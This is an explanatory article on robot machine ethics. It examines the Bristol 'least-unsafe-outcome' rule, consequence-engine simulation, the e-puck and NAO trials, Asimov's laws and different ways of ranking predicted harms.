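# Decision Rules for Robots When Every Option Harms a Person

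## What is the rule, and what problem does it solve?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take ethical considerations into account when they choose what to do. Much of it concerns robots that move among people. Engineers usually try to make these robots safe by keeping them from doing anything dangerous. For example, a robot slows down near a person, steers around her, and stops if she steps in front of it. This works well when the robot is the source of the danger. But it doesn't help when the danger comes from somewhere else and the robot could do something about it, and it stops the robot from helping when the only way to help is slightly dangerous.

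In 2014, roboticists Alan Winfield and Wenguo Liu of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Christian Blum of the Humboldt University in Berlin proposed a rule for cases where every option harms a person. While no person's safety depends on the robot's next move, the robot takes only actions that are safe for itself. When a person's safety does depend on it, the robot takes the action that leaves that person least badly off, even if it does them some harm. This could fairly be called the "least-unsafe-outcome rule." They also ran a version on small wheeled robots, with a second robot standing in for the person.

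### The robot, the hole and the person

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) introduces the rule with an example in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole big and deep enough to be a serious hazard to either. The robot can sense the hole and the person. It can move ahead and to the left, straight ahead, or ahead and to the right, or it can stand still. Before it acts, a simulator inside its control system, which the paper calls a consequence engine, plays out all four options and predicts where the robot and the person will end up.

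Each predicted outcome then gets a harm score, a number for how bad it is for one individual. The scale runs from 0, which means safe, to 10, which means fatal. A low-speed collision gets a 4, on the grounds that it is unsafe but probably not very risky. Falling into the hole gets a 10. The robot and the person receive separate scores, so four actions produce eight numbers:

| Robot's action | Harm score for the robot | Harm score for the person | Predicted outcome |
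|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |

Winfield and his co-authors chose these numbers by hand to illustrate the point, not from measurements. If the robot looks only at its own column, it has two good options, turning left and standing still. But the person's column has a 10 in every row except one, so the robot can help her only by getting in her way, which means bumping into her.

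The rule itself has two branches:

- If "for all robot actions, the human is equally safe", output the safe actions. The authors label these the default safe actions.
- Otherwise, output the "action(s) for least unsafe human outcome(s)". The authors label this the ethical action.

In the table, the person's scores for the four actions are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because the scores differ, she is not equally safe under all four actions, and the default branch does not apply. The robot therefore chooses the action with the lowest score in her column, which is "ahead right" with a 4, and drives into her.

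The rule doesn't use the scores in the robot's own column. "Ahead right" gives the robot a 4 when another option would give it a 0, and the rule would still select it if the robot's score were 10. The size of the gap between the person's scores doesn't matter either. If the collision rated a 9, the robot would still choose it, because 9 is less than 10. The scores only need to put the outcomes in the right order, though even that is hard once there are several people or several kinds of injury.

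Suppose the person turns round and walks away from the hole. Her score is then 0 whatever the robot does, so the default branch applies, and "safe" in that branch means safe for the robot. The rule eliminates "ahead", which would put the robot in the hole, but does not choose among the remaining actions. The book chapter *Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) shows how that choice is made in an example with no people. A robot has a wall to its left and a hole in front, so only going right and standing still are safe. The simulator passes those two actions to the robot's normal controller, which chooses to go right because that takes the robot closer to its destination. Most of the time, then, a robot with this rule behaves like any other careful robot and carries on with its task.

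A robot that only avoids collisions handles the wall and the hole equally well, but it lets a person walking towards the hole fall in. It rules out "ahead" because of the hole and "ahead right" because of the collision, which leaves turning left or standing still. Its rule gives no reason to prefer either, since her outcome scores a 10 both ways. By the robot's own standard, nothing has gone wrong, because it touched nobody and damaged nothing. More caution of the same kind, such as a larger safety distance around people, would not help, because the robot would only rule out "ahead right" sooner.

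### Asimov's laws

Science fiction addressed this problem first, in Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story "Runaround", which gave robots three laws. Under the first law, a robot "may not injure" a person or let one come to harm "through inaction". Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. Under the third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two.

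Winfield and colleagues remark that their rule matches Asimov's first law surprisingly well. The robot normally avoids colliding with people, which corresponds to "may not injure". It will sometimes stop avoiding them to keep a person from harm, which corresponds to "through inaction". In his chapter, Winfield says the rule also matches the third law, because a robot in the default branch protects itself unless a person's safety is at stake. Nothing in the rule corresponds to the second law, since the robot takes no orders and the person by the hole cannot tell it to leave her alone.

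The match with Asimov's first law is a little looser than this suggests. In the hole example, the two halves of the law conflict. If the robot collides with the person, it injures her, and if it doesn't, it allows her to come to harm through inaction. Every action on the list breaks the law, and the law's wording does not settle which breach is worse. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, count the lack of any way to resolve such conflicts among the standard objections to Asimov's scheme. The 2014 rule resolves this one by scoring harm the robot causes and harm it fails to prevent on the same scale, then choosing the action with the smaller harm. Many people would object on moral grounds to a robot treating the two kinds of harm alike.

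The philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) raised a different worry about the first law. A robot that followed it literally might have to roam the world looking for people to protect, and a robot assistant might keep interfering with its owner's plans because most plans involve some risk. The rule doesn't require a robot to roam, because it covers only a person the robot can already sense and the few actions available at that moment. But it might still lead to interference, because any difference in the person's scores switches off the default branch.

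Researchers have long used Asimov's laws as a test case. Bremner and colleagues programmed them into a real robot, but said they chose the laws because they are simple and famous, not because they are a workable code of ethics. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes them among its hand-written sets of rules for robots, along with the "zeroth law" about protecting humanity that Asimov added in 1985.

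The 2014 authors wrote that seeming to implement part of Asimov's laws does not make a robot ethical "in any formal sense", meaning a sense that an ethicist might accept. They did claim that they could see a route towards engineering a "minimally ethical" robot. That seems about right for a rule with one value (physical safety), one person to protect and one number to minimise.

### Forbidding an action and requiring one

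The rule had a forerunner in military robotics. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that the field generally credits Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech with the first working example of machine ethics, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor was a separate module that intercepted any lethal action the weapon system proposed, checked it against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocked it if it violated them. If the action passed, the governor looked for the weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage.

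The Bristol robot, like Arkin's system, has an ethical layer, a separate module that checks proposed actions on ethical grounds. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) puts the two designs in the same family and notes that both judge single actions or short plans and keep no running account of the robot's behavior over time. Arkin's governor can only block an action the system proposes, such as firing a weapon, whereas the least-unsafe-outcome rule can redirect a robot that was heading elsewhere into a person's path. Dennis and Fisher call the first kind of system reactive and the second proactive, and they observe that most of the systems built by 2018 were reactive. Bremner and colleagues cite Asimov's "through inaction" clause as the reason a veto is not enough.

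People are still building filters, such as the one for robot arms described in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026). A small language model reads a description of the task and estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor multiplies that probability by 0.6, adds two smaller terms for the model's uncertainty, and compares the total with a threshold. If the total is below the threshold, the arm does the task; otherwise it moves to a preset safe pose. The tests were all in simulation, and the model was only about 72–73 per cent accurate. It passed 419 of the 1,285 ethically sensitive cases as acceptable. Even with a perfect model, the governor could only carry on or retreat, and in the hole example the person needs the robot to do something else.

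Winfield argues in his chapter that filters have an advantage, which is that adding one cannot make a robot less safe than it was before. He first describes the simulator as a "safety governor" that only removes unsafe actions from the controller's list. If it judges a safe action to be unsafe, the robot is merely more cautious than it needs to be. If it judges an unsafe action to be safe, the robot does what it might have done anyway. The argument holds as a rough guide, but a filter that made both mistakes at once, removing the one good action and passing a bad one, would leave the robot worse off.

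It does not hold for a rule that can require an action. Suppose the robot wrongly predicts that a person is about to walk into the hole, when she has seen it and is about to turn. The rule now makes the robot collide with her, though she was in no danger. Without the rule, it would have gone round her. The ability to rescue people therefore also creates a new way to hurt them, and much depends on how accurate the robot's predictions are.

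The rule can also require only actions that are already on the robot's list. If "ahead right" were not in the table, the three remaining values in the person's column would all be 10. Under a literal reading of the rule, she would then be "equally safe" under every action, so the default branch would apply and the robot would turn left or stand still while she falls. Bremner and colleagues conclude that an ethical layer should be able to generate its own actions when the ones it receives are not good enough, and they added a planner to theirs to do this.

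### How ethical is such a robot?

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, sorts machines into four types of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that gives out the right amount of money or an aircraft warning system. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when its principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

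In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield uses this scheme to classify his own robot. A robot that halts when somebody walks in front of it is an implicit agent, because its designers did the ethical thinking in advance. He argues that his robot is an explicit agent because it predicts the consequences of its actions and applies a rule about harm to choose among them. He calls it an "ethical zombie" and does not claim that it is a full agent, since it has no choice about following the rule and cannot justify its decisions afterwards.

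Dennis and Fisher also class the robot as explicit, but the case is borderline. They read Moor as expecting explicit agents to be able to justify their choices, and Winfield says his robot cannot do this. The robot also has only one principle, so it never has to resolve a conflict between principles. The case for calling it explicit is that its rule does not mention holes and applies to any hazard the simulator can represent, whereas Moor's implicit agents respond automatically to fixed situations. Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be "only a matter of degree", and this robot looks like one of those cases.

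Winfield also asked a moral philosopher, Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whether the robot counted as ethical. She thought it did, in a limited sense. The rule is consequentialist, meaning it judges actions by their results alone. Many philosophers think other things matter too, but nearly any plausible moral theory gives results some weight. So the robot takes into account one kind of moral consideration, she wrote, and Winfield could say that much without claiming that it chooses the right action all things considered.

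## How does a robot predict what its actions will do to a person?

Winfield and colleagues set the harm scores for the hole example by hand. A working robot has to calculate these scores itself, and keep recalculating them while it and the person are moving. In the 2014 design, the consequence engine does this.

### Inside the consequence engine

Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, lists three parts of the simulator: a model of the world with its physics, a model of the robot and of anyone else nearby, and an exact copy of the program that controls the real robot. Because of the copy, a simulated robot on its way to some point should swerve and stop much as the real one would. The engine then works through a cycle:

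1. A tracking system finds where the robot and the person are and which way they are heading, and the engine sets up the simulation to match.
2. The engine picks one possible next action and plays it forward, moving the simulated person as well as the simulated robot.
3. An evaluator turns the predicted outcome into a harm score for each of them.
4. The engine repeats this for every other action on the list, and a separate piece of logic applies the least-unsafe-outcome rule to the scores.
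5. The results go to the part of the robot's controller that selects actions.

The controller receives nothing until the engine has tested the whole list. Then the engine throws away its predictions and starts again from fresh positions.

The consequence engine runs alongside the robot's normal controller, and the robot can drive without it. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) describes the engine as a governor that only inhibits bad actions. But inhibiting every action except one in effect selects that one. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) says the engine may also recommend new actions, for instance to prevent an accident.

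### Thirty actions every half second

The engine has to finish its cycle before the situation changes much, which limits how many actions it can test. Winfield and colleagues refreshed theirs every 0.5 seconds. Their simulator, an open-source program called Stage, ran at about 600 times real time, so it could simulate 0.5 × 600 = 300 seconds of movement per cycle. They simulated 10 seconds for each action, so the robot could test about 30 actions. If they had simulated 20 seconds for each, it could have tested only 15. A more realistic simulator that ran at 60 times real time could have tested only three actions at 10 seconds each.

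The group defined its 30 actions by laying a six-by-five grid of points over a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal. Each action was to drive to one of those points, some of which were inside the hole. Covering the whole 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena would have exceeded the budget. These settings seem to have worked well for the group, since *Experiments in artificial culture*, a later account of the engine, still gives 30 actions, 10 seconds and half a second as typical.

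The e-puck, a small wheeled robot, did not have the computing power to run Stage, so the simulator, the rest of the engine and the action selection ran on a laptop that communicated with it over WiFi. An external tracking system supplied everyone's positions. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and the team programmed the map into the simulation beforehand, so the robot could not respond to any change in its surroundings. The robot's infrared sensors only stopped it from bumping into things at close range.

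According to Robohub's post, the simulator is "logically" inside the robot even though it runs on a laptop. That seems reasonable for a proof of principle, and a faster onboard computer would remove the need for the laptop. The tracking and the map are harder to justify, because a robot on a pavement would have to detect the hole and the pedestrian with its own sensors, and the experiment left that out.

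### The e-puck trials

In trial 1 the robot was alone. Winfield and colleagues placed its start and goal so that the direct route ran through the hole. The engine penalised actions that ended in the hole, and the robot went round it every time.

Trial 2 added a proxy human, a second e-puck that drove straight for the hole and could not detect it. The ethical robot set off towards its own goal as before. In the run the team describes in detail, the engine predicted about four seconds in that the proxy would reach the hole, and the robot left its route to cut the proxy off. It had intercepted the proxy by 5.6 seconds and reached its own goal by 14.8 seconds. The robot diverted the proxy in every run, though the team does not say how many runs either trial had. It did much worse when a second proxy was also in danger.

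The robot and the proxy never collided in the arena as they do in the hole example. The proxy had a simple program for steering around obstacles, so it turned aside when the robot came close. Winfield said in his 2025 talk that the harm score of 4 stood for a collision, but that in practice there was only obstacle avoidance, "so no collision at all". The trial therefore shows that a robot can predict a danger to someone else and act in time to prevent it, but it doesn't test the more controversial thing the rule allows, which is accepting a small harm to a person to avoid a large one.

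### Humanoid robots that take orders

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the idea to a pair of NAO robots, small humanoids that walk and recognise speech, and gave it a more general architecture. Most robot controllers, they argue, have three layers. The top layer sets goals, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle layer breaks a goal into tasks, such as following a corridor, and the bottom layer turns tasks into movements. They added a fourth layer for ethics. Its simulation module predicts the outcome of each option, and its evaluation module combines the predictions for each option into a single value. They concede that people probably have no separate part of the mind for ethics, but engineers can inspect a separate layer without taking the rest of the controller apart.

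The arena held two small tables, A and B, and the experimenters could label either one dangerous. About once a second, the robot compared the direction of the proxy's gaze with the direction of each table to work out which one the proxy was heading for. It then tested up to five options: walking to A, to B, or to one of three points on the proxy's predicted path. It discarded any point that the proxy would reach first. Five is far fewer than 30, and Vanderelst and Winfield defend the small number partly by citing research in which people seemed to weigh only two or three strategies at a time.

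Unlike the 2014 robot, this one could take spoken orders from the proxy, using speech recognition, so the experimenters could test all three of Asimov's laws and their order of priority. They ran four experiments with five trials each, changing only the starting goals, the command and which table was dangerous between experiments.

| Experiment | What the proxy human did | Where the robot was meant to go | What the robot did |
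|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still and gave no order | B, which was dangerous | Went to A instead |
| Obedience | Stood still and ordered the robot to B | B, which was dangerous | Went to B |
| Human safety | Walked towards A, which was dangerous | B | Stopped the proxy, then went to B |
| Human safety against an order | Ordered the robot to B, then walked towards A, which was dangerous | B | Stopped the proxy, then went to B |

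In the human safety experiment, the robot ended up closer to the dangerous table than the proxy did, so it put the proxy's safety ahead of its own. The last row is a weaker test than its name suggests, because the robot disobeyed only by arriving late, and the order sent it to the table it was already heading for in the previous experiment. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), the preprint of the same study, includes a variation that serves as a control. The proxy walked towards a safe table, and the robot had orders to go to the dangerous one. The robot went straight there, which suggests that it departs from an order only when it predicts harm to the proxy.

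### Generating a rescue when one is needed

Both robots were given their rescue options. The e-puck's grid happened to include points in the proxy's way, and the NAO's controller always suggested points on the proxy's path when the proxy was moving. Bremner and colleagues object that this won't scale, because outside a small arena there are far too many places a robot could go. They also point out that engineers lose the benefit of a separate ethical layer if they have to rewrite the main controller to suggest rescues.

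In the 2019 version, again on NAO robots, the ethical layer first simulates the tasks that the controller proposes. If at least one of them keeps the person far enough from danger, the layer chooses among those tasks and its built-in planner does not run. If they all leave her too close to danger, the planner produces three new options. The first is the earliest point on her predicted path that the robot can reach before she does, and the other two are further along the path. The layer simulates these too, then compares all the options. A data recorder logs the positions, the predictions and the reasoning behind each choice, so that an investigator can trace a bad decision back to a bad prediction.

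Bremner and colleagues repeated the four NAO experiments and got the behaviour they wanted in each. They report one demonstration trial per experiment, which they describe as representative of several. Their test of a conflict between rescuing the proxy and obeying it was harder than the earlier one, because the proxy ordered the robot to the dangerous table while also walking there. The robot stopped the proxy, then walked on to the dangerous table alone, as ordered.

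In one rescue trial, the simulation mispredicted how long the robots would take to walk, so the ethical robot met the proxy from the side instead of on its path. The rescue still worked because the robot revised its plan about once a second. In a fifth experiment, the team added a rule that, while the person is still far from danger, the robot should prefer a meeting point where it will have longer to wait. The robot was then standing on the path when the proxy arrived, but much closer to the dangerous table. A later meeting point leaves more room for timing errors but less room for a second attempt. The team also shrank the zone that counted as dangerous for this run, so the new rule may not account for the whole difference.

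They acknowledge that the planner's rule of thumb, designed for this one arena, does not generalise well and probably misses the best plans even there. The planner can also suggest only places to stand, so it would not have found the option of calling out to the person, even if that would have been enough.

### What the robots assumed about people

All three systems used similar, very simple models of a person. The 2014 robot assumed that the proxy would keep its current speed and heading. The NAO robots guessed which object the proxy was walking towards, using its gaze in the 2017 study and its direction of travel in the 2019 study, and then assumed it would walk there in a straight line. The guess was easy because the arena had only two tables.

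Frequent refreshing makes up for a lot of this. Winfield and colleagues note that their proxy did not drive in a perfectly straight line either, and that the error shrank as the robot got closer. But refreshing worked so well partly because the robots moved slowly. The 2014 paper gives the robot's top speed as 1.0 metre per second in one place, but elsewhere gives a maximum of 1 metre in 10 seconds for the robot and 0.7 metres for the proxy. At the slower pace, the proxy moved about 3.5 centimetres between predictions. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second would move 70 centimetres, which is more than the width of the hole. The ethical robot was also faster than the proxy in all three studies, and about twice as fast or more in the NAO experiments. A delivery robot chasing a pedestrian wouldn't have that advantage.

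In both NAO studies, the robot also relied on a simulation that assumed the proxy would stop within half a metre of the robot. The proxy did stop, but the same researchers had programmed it to, so these experiments hardly tested the model of human behaviour. Once the proxy had stopped, the robot no longer classified it as in danger and returned to its own task. A real person might wait for the robot to leave and then walk on towards the table. The robot would detect this at its next refresh, but by then it might be too far away to help.

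In his 2018 paper, Winfield defends the straight-line model as not unreasonable for somebody who isn't looking where she is going, perhaps because she is staring at her phone. That is a good point, since a distracted person is the most likely to walk into a hole. But the model also assumes that she reliably notices the robot and stops for it, which fits badly with her being too distracted to notice the hole.

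The same paper describes two experiments in which the robot only had to avoid other robots. In the first, a robot with a consequence engine travelled down a corridor among five others that moved at random. It went slightly further than a robot that only reacted to obstacles, but the chance of another robot coming inside its safety radius fell to zero. Scientific American reported that it took 50 per cent longer to get through than when it went straight across without anticipating the others. In the second experiment, two robots with consequence engines approached each other, each assuming that the other would keep going straight. They passed without trouble in four runs out of five. In the remaining run, each predicted the other's movement wrongly, so both turned the same way at once and briefly kept getting in each other's way.

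A robot whose model ignores the other party's reactions will keep making this mistake. Winfield suggests that the robot instead run its whole consequence engine from the other agent's position, as if that agent were a copy of itself. This could work well between two identical robots, but a pedestrian is not a copy of the robot, so somebody would still have to supply a model of her.

### Simulating outcomes or learning them

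A robot can also predict what an action will do by association, which Vanderelst and Winfield contrast with simulation in the 2016 preprint. The robot stores a link between each action and its usual outcome. An engineer can write the links as a lookup table, or the robot can learn them from examples. The preprint's example of a learned link is a neural network that predicted how a robot's sensor readings would change after a given movement.

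Association generally needs less computing because the robot looks up the answer instead of simulating the scene. Simulation works better in new situations. If a hole is in a new spot, a lookup table has no entry for it, but a simulator with the hole on its map can still predict that the person will fall in. Designers therefore don't have to list every hazard in advance, but they do have to build the models. *Artificial consciousness*, a 2023 paper reviewing simulation from outside, considers this the approach's weakness.

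Both methods can be crude or detailed, and Vanderelst and Winfield consider theirs one of the cruder simulations. They call a general and reliable model of human behaviour a "daunting challenge", but they think models for particular settings may be enough. The published version mentions some existing models, including one that a robot shopping assistant uses to decide when to approach a customer and one that a nursing robot uses to estimate a patient's comfort as it lifts her out of bed.

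### Better predictions of human movement

Most research on predicting how people move is for robots designed to stay out of their way. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, describes the current methods. The simplest assumes that people move at a constant velocity. Social force models treat people as though physical forces steered them towards their goals and away from each other. Learned predictors output several possible paths with a probability for each. These probabilities would be useful to a rescuer, but the 2014 rule can't use them because it gives each action a single outcome. Interaction-aware planners model how people will react to the robot's own plan. They come closest to what a robot would need for a rescue, since the rescues in Bristol worked entirely through the proxy's reaction.

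The dissertation studies methods that do not assume that anyone else will help to avoid a collision. This is the cautious choice for a robot that only has to avoid hitting people, although planners in dense crowds sometimes find no permissible way forward and freeze. A rescuing robot can't be cautious in the same way, because if it assumes that the person will walk on regardless, it will predict that standing in her path either has no effect or causes a collision.

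Straight-line prediction has lasted partly because a more detailed model of how someone moves can give a worse forecast. *SANDO* (2026) describes a planner for robots in unfamiliar surroundings, which tracks moving obstacles from sensor data and needs no prior map. It estimates each obstacle's acceleration, because a person may be stopping or turning, but leaves the acceleration out when it predicts where the person will be. If the estimated velocity is wrong by δv, the predicted position after t seconds is wrong by δv × t. If the estimated acceleration is wrong by δa, the error is ½ × δa × t², which grows much faster. Suppose the velocity is off by 0.1 metres per second and the acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared. After one second, the velocity error has shifted the prediction by 10 centimetres and the acceleration error by 5 centimetres. After ten seconds, which is how far the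 e-puck looked ahead, the shifts are 1 metre and 5 metres. Acceleration estimates also tend to be noisier than velocity estimates.

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested with real people how much prediction matters. Eighty participants in Michigan and Toulouse worked in pairs, building towers of blocks in a small space while a robot drove back and forth between them. Each pair did five trials, one for each prediction method: the robot ignored people, assumed they would stand still, assumed they would move at constant velocity, used a learned model, or used a planner that assumes people and robots cooperate to avoid each other.

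Researchers usually grade predictors by average displacement error, the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions. Stratton and colleagues found that this score did not reliably predict how well the robot navigated or what people thought of it. This matters in a rescue too, because a 30-centimetre error along the person's path may make no difference, but the same error to the side can change whether the robot predicts that she will miss the hole.

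The study's other main finding was that people often did not return the robot's cooperation, and the cooperative planners did no better than simpler ones. The Bristol rescues depended on the proxy giving way every time, and this finding suggests that a robot shouldn't count on people to stop. It doesn't show that people would push past a rescuer, because the participants were not walking into danger and the robot was not trying to block them.

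Only some of the older limits have eased since 2014. Planners like *SANDO* can track moving obstacles without a map of the area, but Stratton and colleagues still assumed their robot could observe people's positions perfectly. Detecting that something is moving is also easier than recognising that a gap in the pavement is dangerous to the person approaching it.

Better motion prediction does not reveal what a person knows. Bremner and colleagues assumed that the human had no idea which objects were dangerous, so their robot would step in front of an electrician on her way to repair a faulty machine. Winfield describes a version in which the robot calls out "danger!" when it predicts that someone is heading for a hazard. If she answers "ok, understood", the robot changes its model of her from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and leaves her alone, even if she keeps going. He tried this only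 with a robot standing in for the person, and it works only if the person can hear the warning and answer in time. But asking her is much easier than trying to work out from the way she walks whether she has seen the hazard.

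## How does the robot decide which outcome is less harmful?

The consequence engine predicts where the robot and the person will end up after each action. The robot has to rank those predictions to choose an action. The Bristol group and its collaborators have ranked them by a strict order of priority, by adding scores together, and by checking whether an outcome is good enough. All three methods send the robot into the person's path in the hole example, but they lead to different actions in other cases, some of them ordinary.

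### People first, then the robot

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the least-unsafe-outcome rule as a filter so that they could check it by computer. The filter uses lexicographic ordering, which means that it compares actions on the most important measure first and uses the next measure only to break ties. Let H be the total of an action's harm scores for people, and R the total for the robot. The filter then has two steps:

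1. Keep every action with the lowest H on the list.
2. Of those, keep every action with the lowest R.

If several actions are left, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

This reproduces both branches of the rule. In the hole example, H is 4 for "ahead right" and 10 for every other action, so only "ahead right" passes the first step. If the person walks away from the hole, H is 0 for every action, so the first step removes nothing. The second step then removes "ahead", which would put the robot in the hole, and leaves the default safe actions.

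The filter also settles two cases that the written rule leaves open. Suppose a fifth action would stop the person just as gently, with a score of 4, but would put the robot in the hole. The written rule outputs both rescues because its second branch doesn't use the robot's scores, while the filter drops the one that wrecks the robot. In the second case, the person is safe whatever happens, but every action is somewhat risky for the robot. Under the written rule, the robot should output its safe actions, but it has none, whereas the filter outputs the least risky action.

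On the other hand, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order, because the filter adds them up. Dennis and colleagues add the scores so that every bad outcome counts and harming fewer people comes out as better, though sharing risk among several people raises other problems. If the robot collides with a person, which scores 4, and she falls into the hole anyway, which scores 10, the total is 14. Three collisions total 12, so the filter treats them as worse than one fatal fall, but Winfield and colleagues gave no reason to think that three collisions are worse than a death.

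Strict priority also means that the robot will drive into the hole to spare somebody a slight bump, because no amount of damage to the robot can outweigh any harm to a person. Dennis and colleagues admit that this is too simple. They suggest that a robot might reasonably move "too close" to a person to avoid being destroyed, but their filter cannot represent such an exception.

### Adding the scores together

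The robot in the 2014 trials used potential functions in place of the rule as written, because Winfield and colleagues needed a formula that could score about 30 actions at once. Potential functions give every point in the arena a value. One function favoured points near the robot's goal. A stronger one favoured points near a proxy human in danger, and stayed at zero unless the danger was imminent. The team says it could have managed without the stronger function, but that the function made the robot react much faster.

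Dennis and colleagues describe the calculation as a weighted sum of four factors: how close an action took the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot, whether it endangered a proxy, and how close it took the robot to the proxies. The robot chose the action with the highest total.

A sum can give a different answer from a priority order. Take two actions, X and Y:

| Action | Harm score for the robot | Harm score for the person | Plain sum |
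|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the robot gives priority to the person, it chooses X, destroying itself to reduce her harm from 4 points to 3. If it simply adds her harm to its own, it chooses Y.

If the person's score is given a weight of w, the total is 10 + 3w for X and 4w for Y, so the robot switches to X once w is above 10. When scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, any weight above 10 makes the sum agree with the priority order in every case, because the smallest difference for the person (1) then outweighs the largest for the robot (10). With decimal scores, a difference of 0.01 for the person requires a weight above 1,000, and no fixed weight is large enough for every possible difference.

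Dennis and colleagues say the 2014 team chose its weights so that the sum would behave like the priority order. The trials couldn't have shown whether it did, because the robot could always intercept one proxy without going into the hole itself, and so never faced a choice like the one between X and Y.

In his 2025 talk, Winfield says both that "ahead right" has the least unsafe outcome for the proxy human and that it has the "lowest combined outcome values". Both are true of the hole table, where the sums are 8 for "ahead right", 20 for "ahead" and 10 for the other two actions. But if the robot were fragile and a collision rated 7 for it instead of 4, "ahead right" would add up to 11, and a robot that chose the lowest sum would stand still and let the person fall. The electronics magazine Elektor reports a talk in which Winfield said more clearly that saving the proxy human "always takes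 precedence", even at the robot's expense.

That seems closer to what he intends. A plain sum treats the loss of a robot as equal to the death of a person, which hardly anybody would defend. A large but limited weight on harm to people is a more realistic alternative to strict priority. With a weight of 100, for example, the robot would accept its own destruction only to spare a person more than 0.1 points of harm. This would keep robots from being destroyed to prevent trivial harm, but somebody would have to decide how much injury to a person a robot is worth.

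Bremner and colleagues accept that a single number summed from all the measures is quick to compute and easy to tune, but they found decisions made that way hard to explain or prove anything about. Their own robot keeps its measures separate and compares them in turn: first the person's distance from danger, then how well the robot carries out an order, then the robot's own distance from danger. An investigator can therefore see which measure decided the robot's choice.

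### How big does a difference have to be?

The NAO robots measured safety by distance. In their preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield turned the predicted final distance from the dangerous table, d, into a safety score between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Higher is safer here, which is the reverse of a harm score. With d in metres, the formula gives these values:

| Distance from the dangerous table | Safety score |
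|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.08 |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 |
| 0.36 m | 0.75 |
| 0.50 m | 0.92 |
| 1.00 m | 0.999 |

The curve is steep close to the table and almost flat beyond half a metre, so a person's exact distance beyond that point has little effect on the robot's decision. Vanderelst and Winfield say they chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and that other values gave similar behaviour.

They counted the proxy as out of danger if its safety score was above 0.75. If the proxy was out of danger and had given no order, the robot added its own safety score to the proxy's. Otherwise, it used the proxy's score alone. This rule combines a sum with a priority order. An option that leaves the proxy in danger scores at most 0.75, and when the proxy has given no order, an option that keeps it out of danger always scores more. The robot's own safety therefore never makes it choose an option that endangers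 the proxy over one that doesn't. Among the options that keep the proxy out of danger, the robot can still trade some of the proxy's safety for its own.

The ethical layer overrode the controller only if the scores of the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2. In the self-preservation trials, walking to the dangerous table scored about 1.1 and walking to the safe one about 2, so the layer overrode the controller. When the proxy ordered the robot to the dangerous table, the robot's own score no longer counted and both options scored the same, so the layer did not override the order.

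In the journal version, Vanderelst and Winfield instead say that the layer overrides the controller if the best option beats the next best by at least 0.2. They wanted to keep noise in the scores from making the robot switch back and forth. But if two rescues score 0.95 and 0.90 and carrying on scores 0.08, the two versions give different results. The preprint's test compares 0.95 with 0.08, so the robot attempts a rescue. The journal's test compares 0.95 with 0.90, and because the difference is less than 0.2, the robot carries on. It would then fail to help somebody because it had two good ways to do so instead of one. The robot did intervene in the trials, so either the rescue options scored far enough apart or the program did not quite match the description. Comparing the best option with whatever the robot is already doing would prevent the switching without this side effect.

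Bremner and colleagues used fixed limits instead. If two tasks both leave the person at least 1.5 metres from danger, both are "good enough", and the robot moves on to the next measure. If only one does, the robot chooses that task. If neither does, it chooses the one that leaves the person further from danger. The limit for the robot's own distance from danger was also 1.5 metres, and an order counted as carried out well enough if the robot ended up within 0.5 metres of its target.

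The team counted a robot as in danger only when it was within a metre of the dangerous object, so the limit left half a metre for errors in the simulation. These numbers also affect how the robot behaves towards people. The team notes that a larger limit for the robot's own safety would make it more inclined to protect itself.

The paper's formal definition has the comparison backwards. Suppose one task leaves a person 2 metres from danger and another leaves her 1 metre from it. According to the paper's explanation, the robot should prefer the first task, but according to the printed inequalities, it should prefer the second. The inequalities for carrying out an order are also reversed, so this looks like a notation error rather than a different rule. In the reported trials, the robot followed the explanation and preferred meeting points that kept the proxy outside the limit. But an engineer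 who copied the printed definition would build a robot that prefers tasks that leave people closer to danger.

### What "equally safe" leaves out

As the hole example showed, a person who will fall in no matter what the robot does also counts as "equally safe", because the rule checks only whether her scores are equal, not whether they are good.

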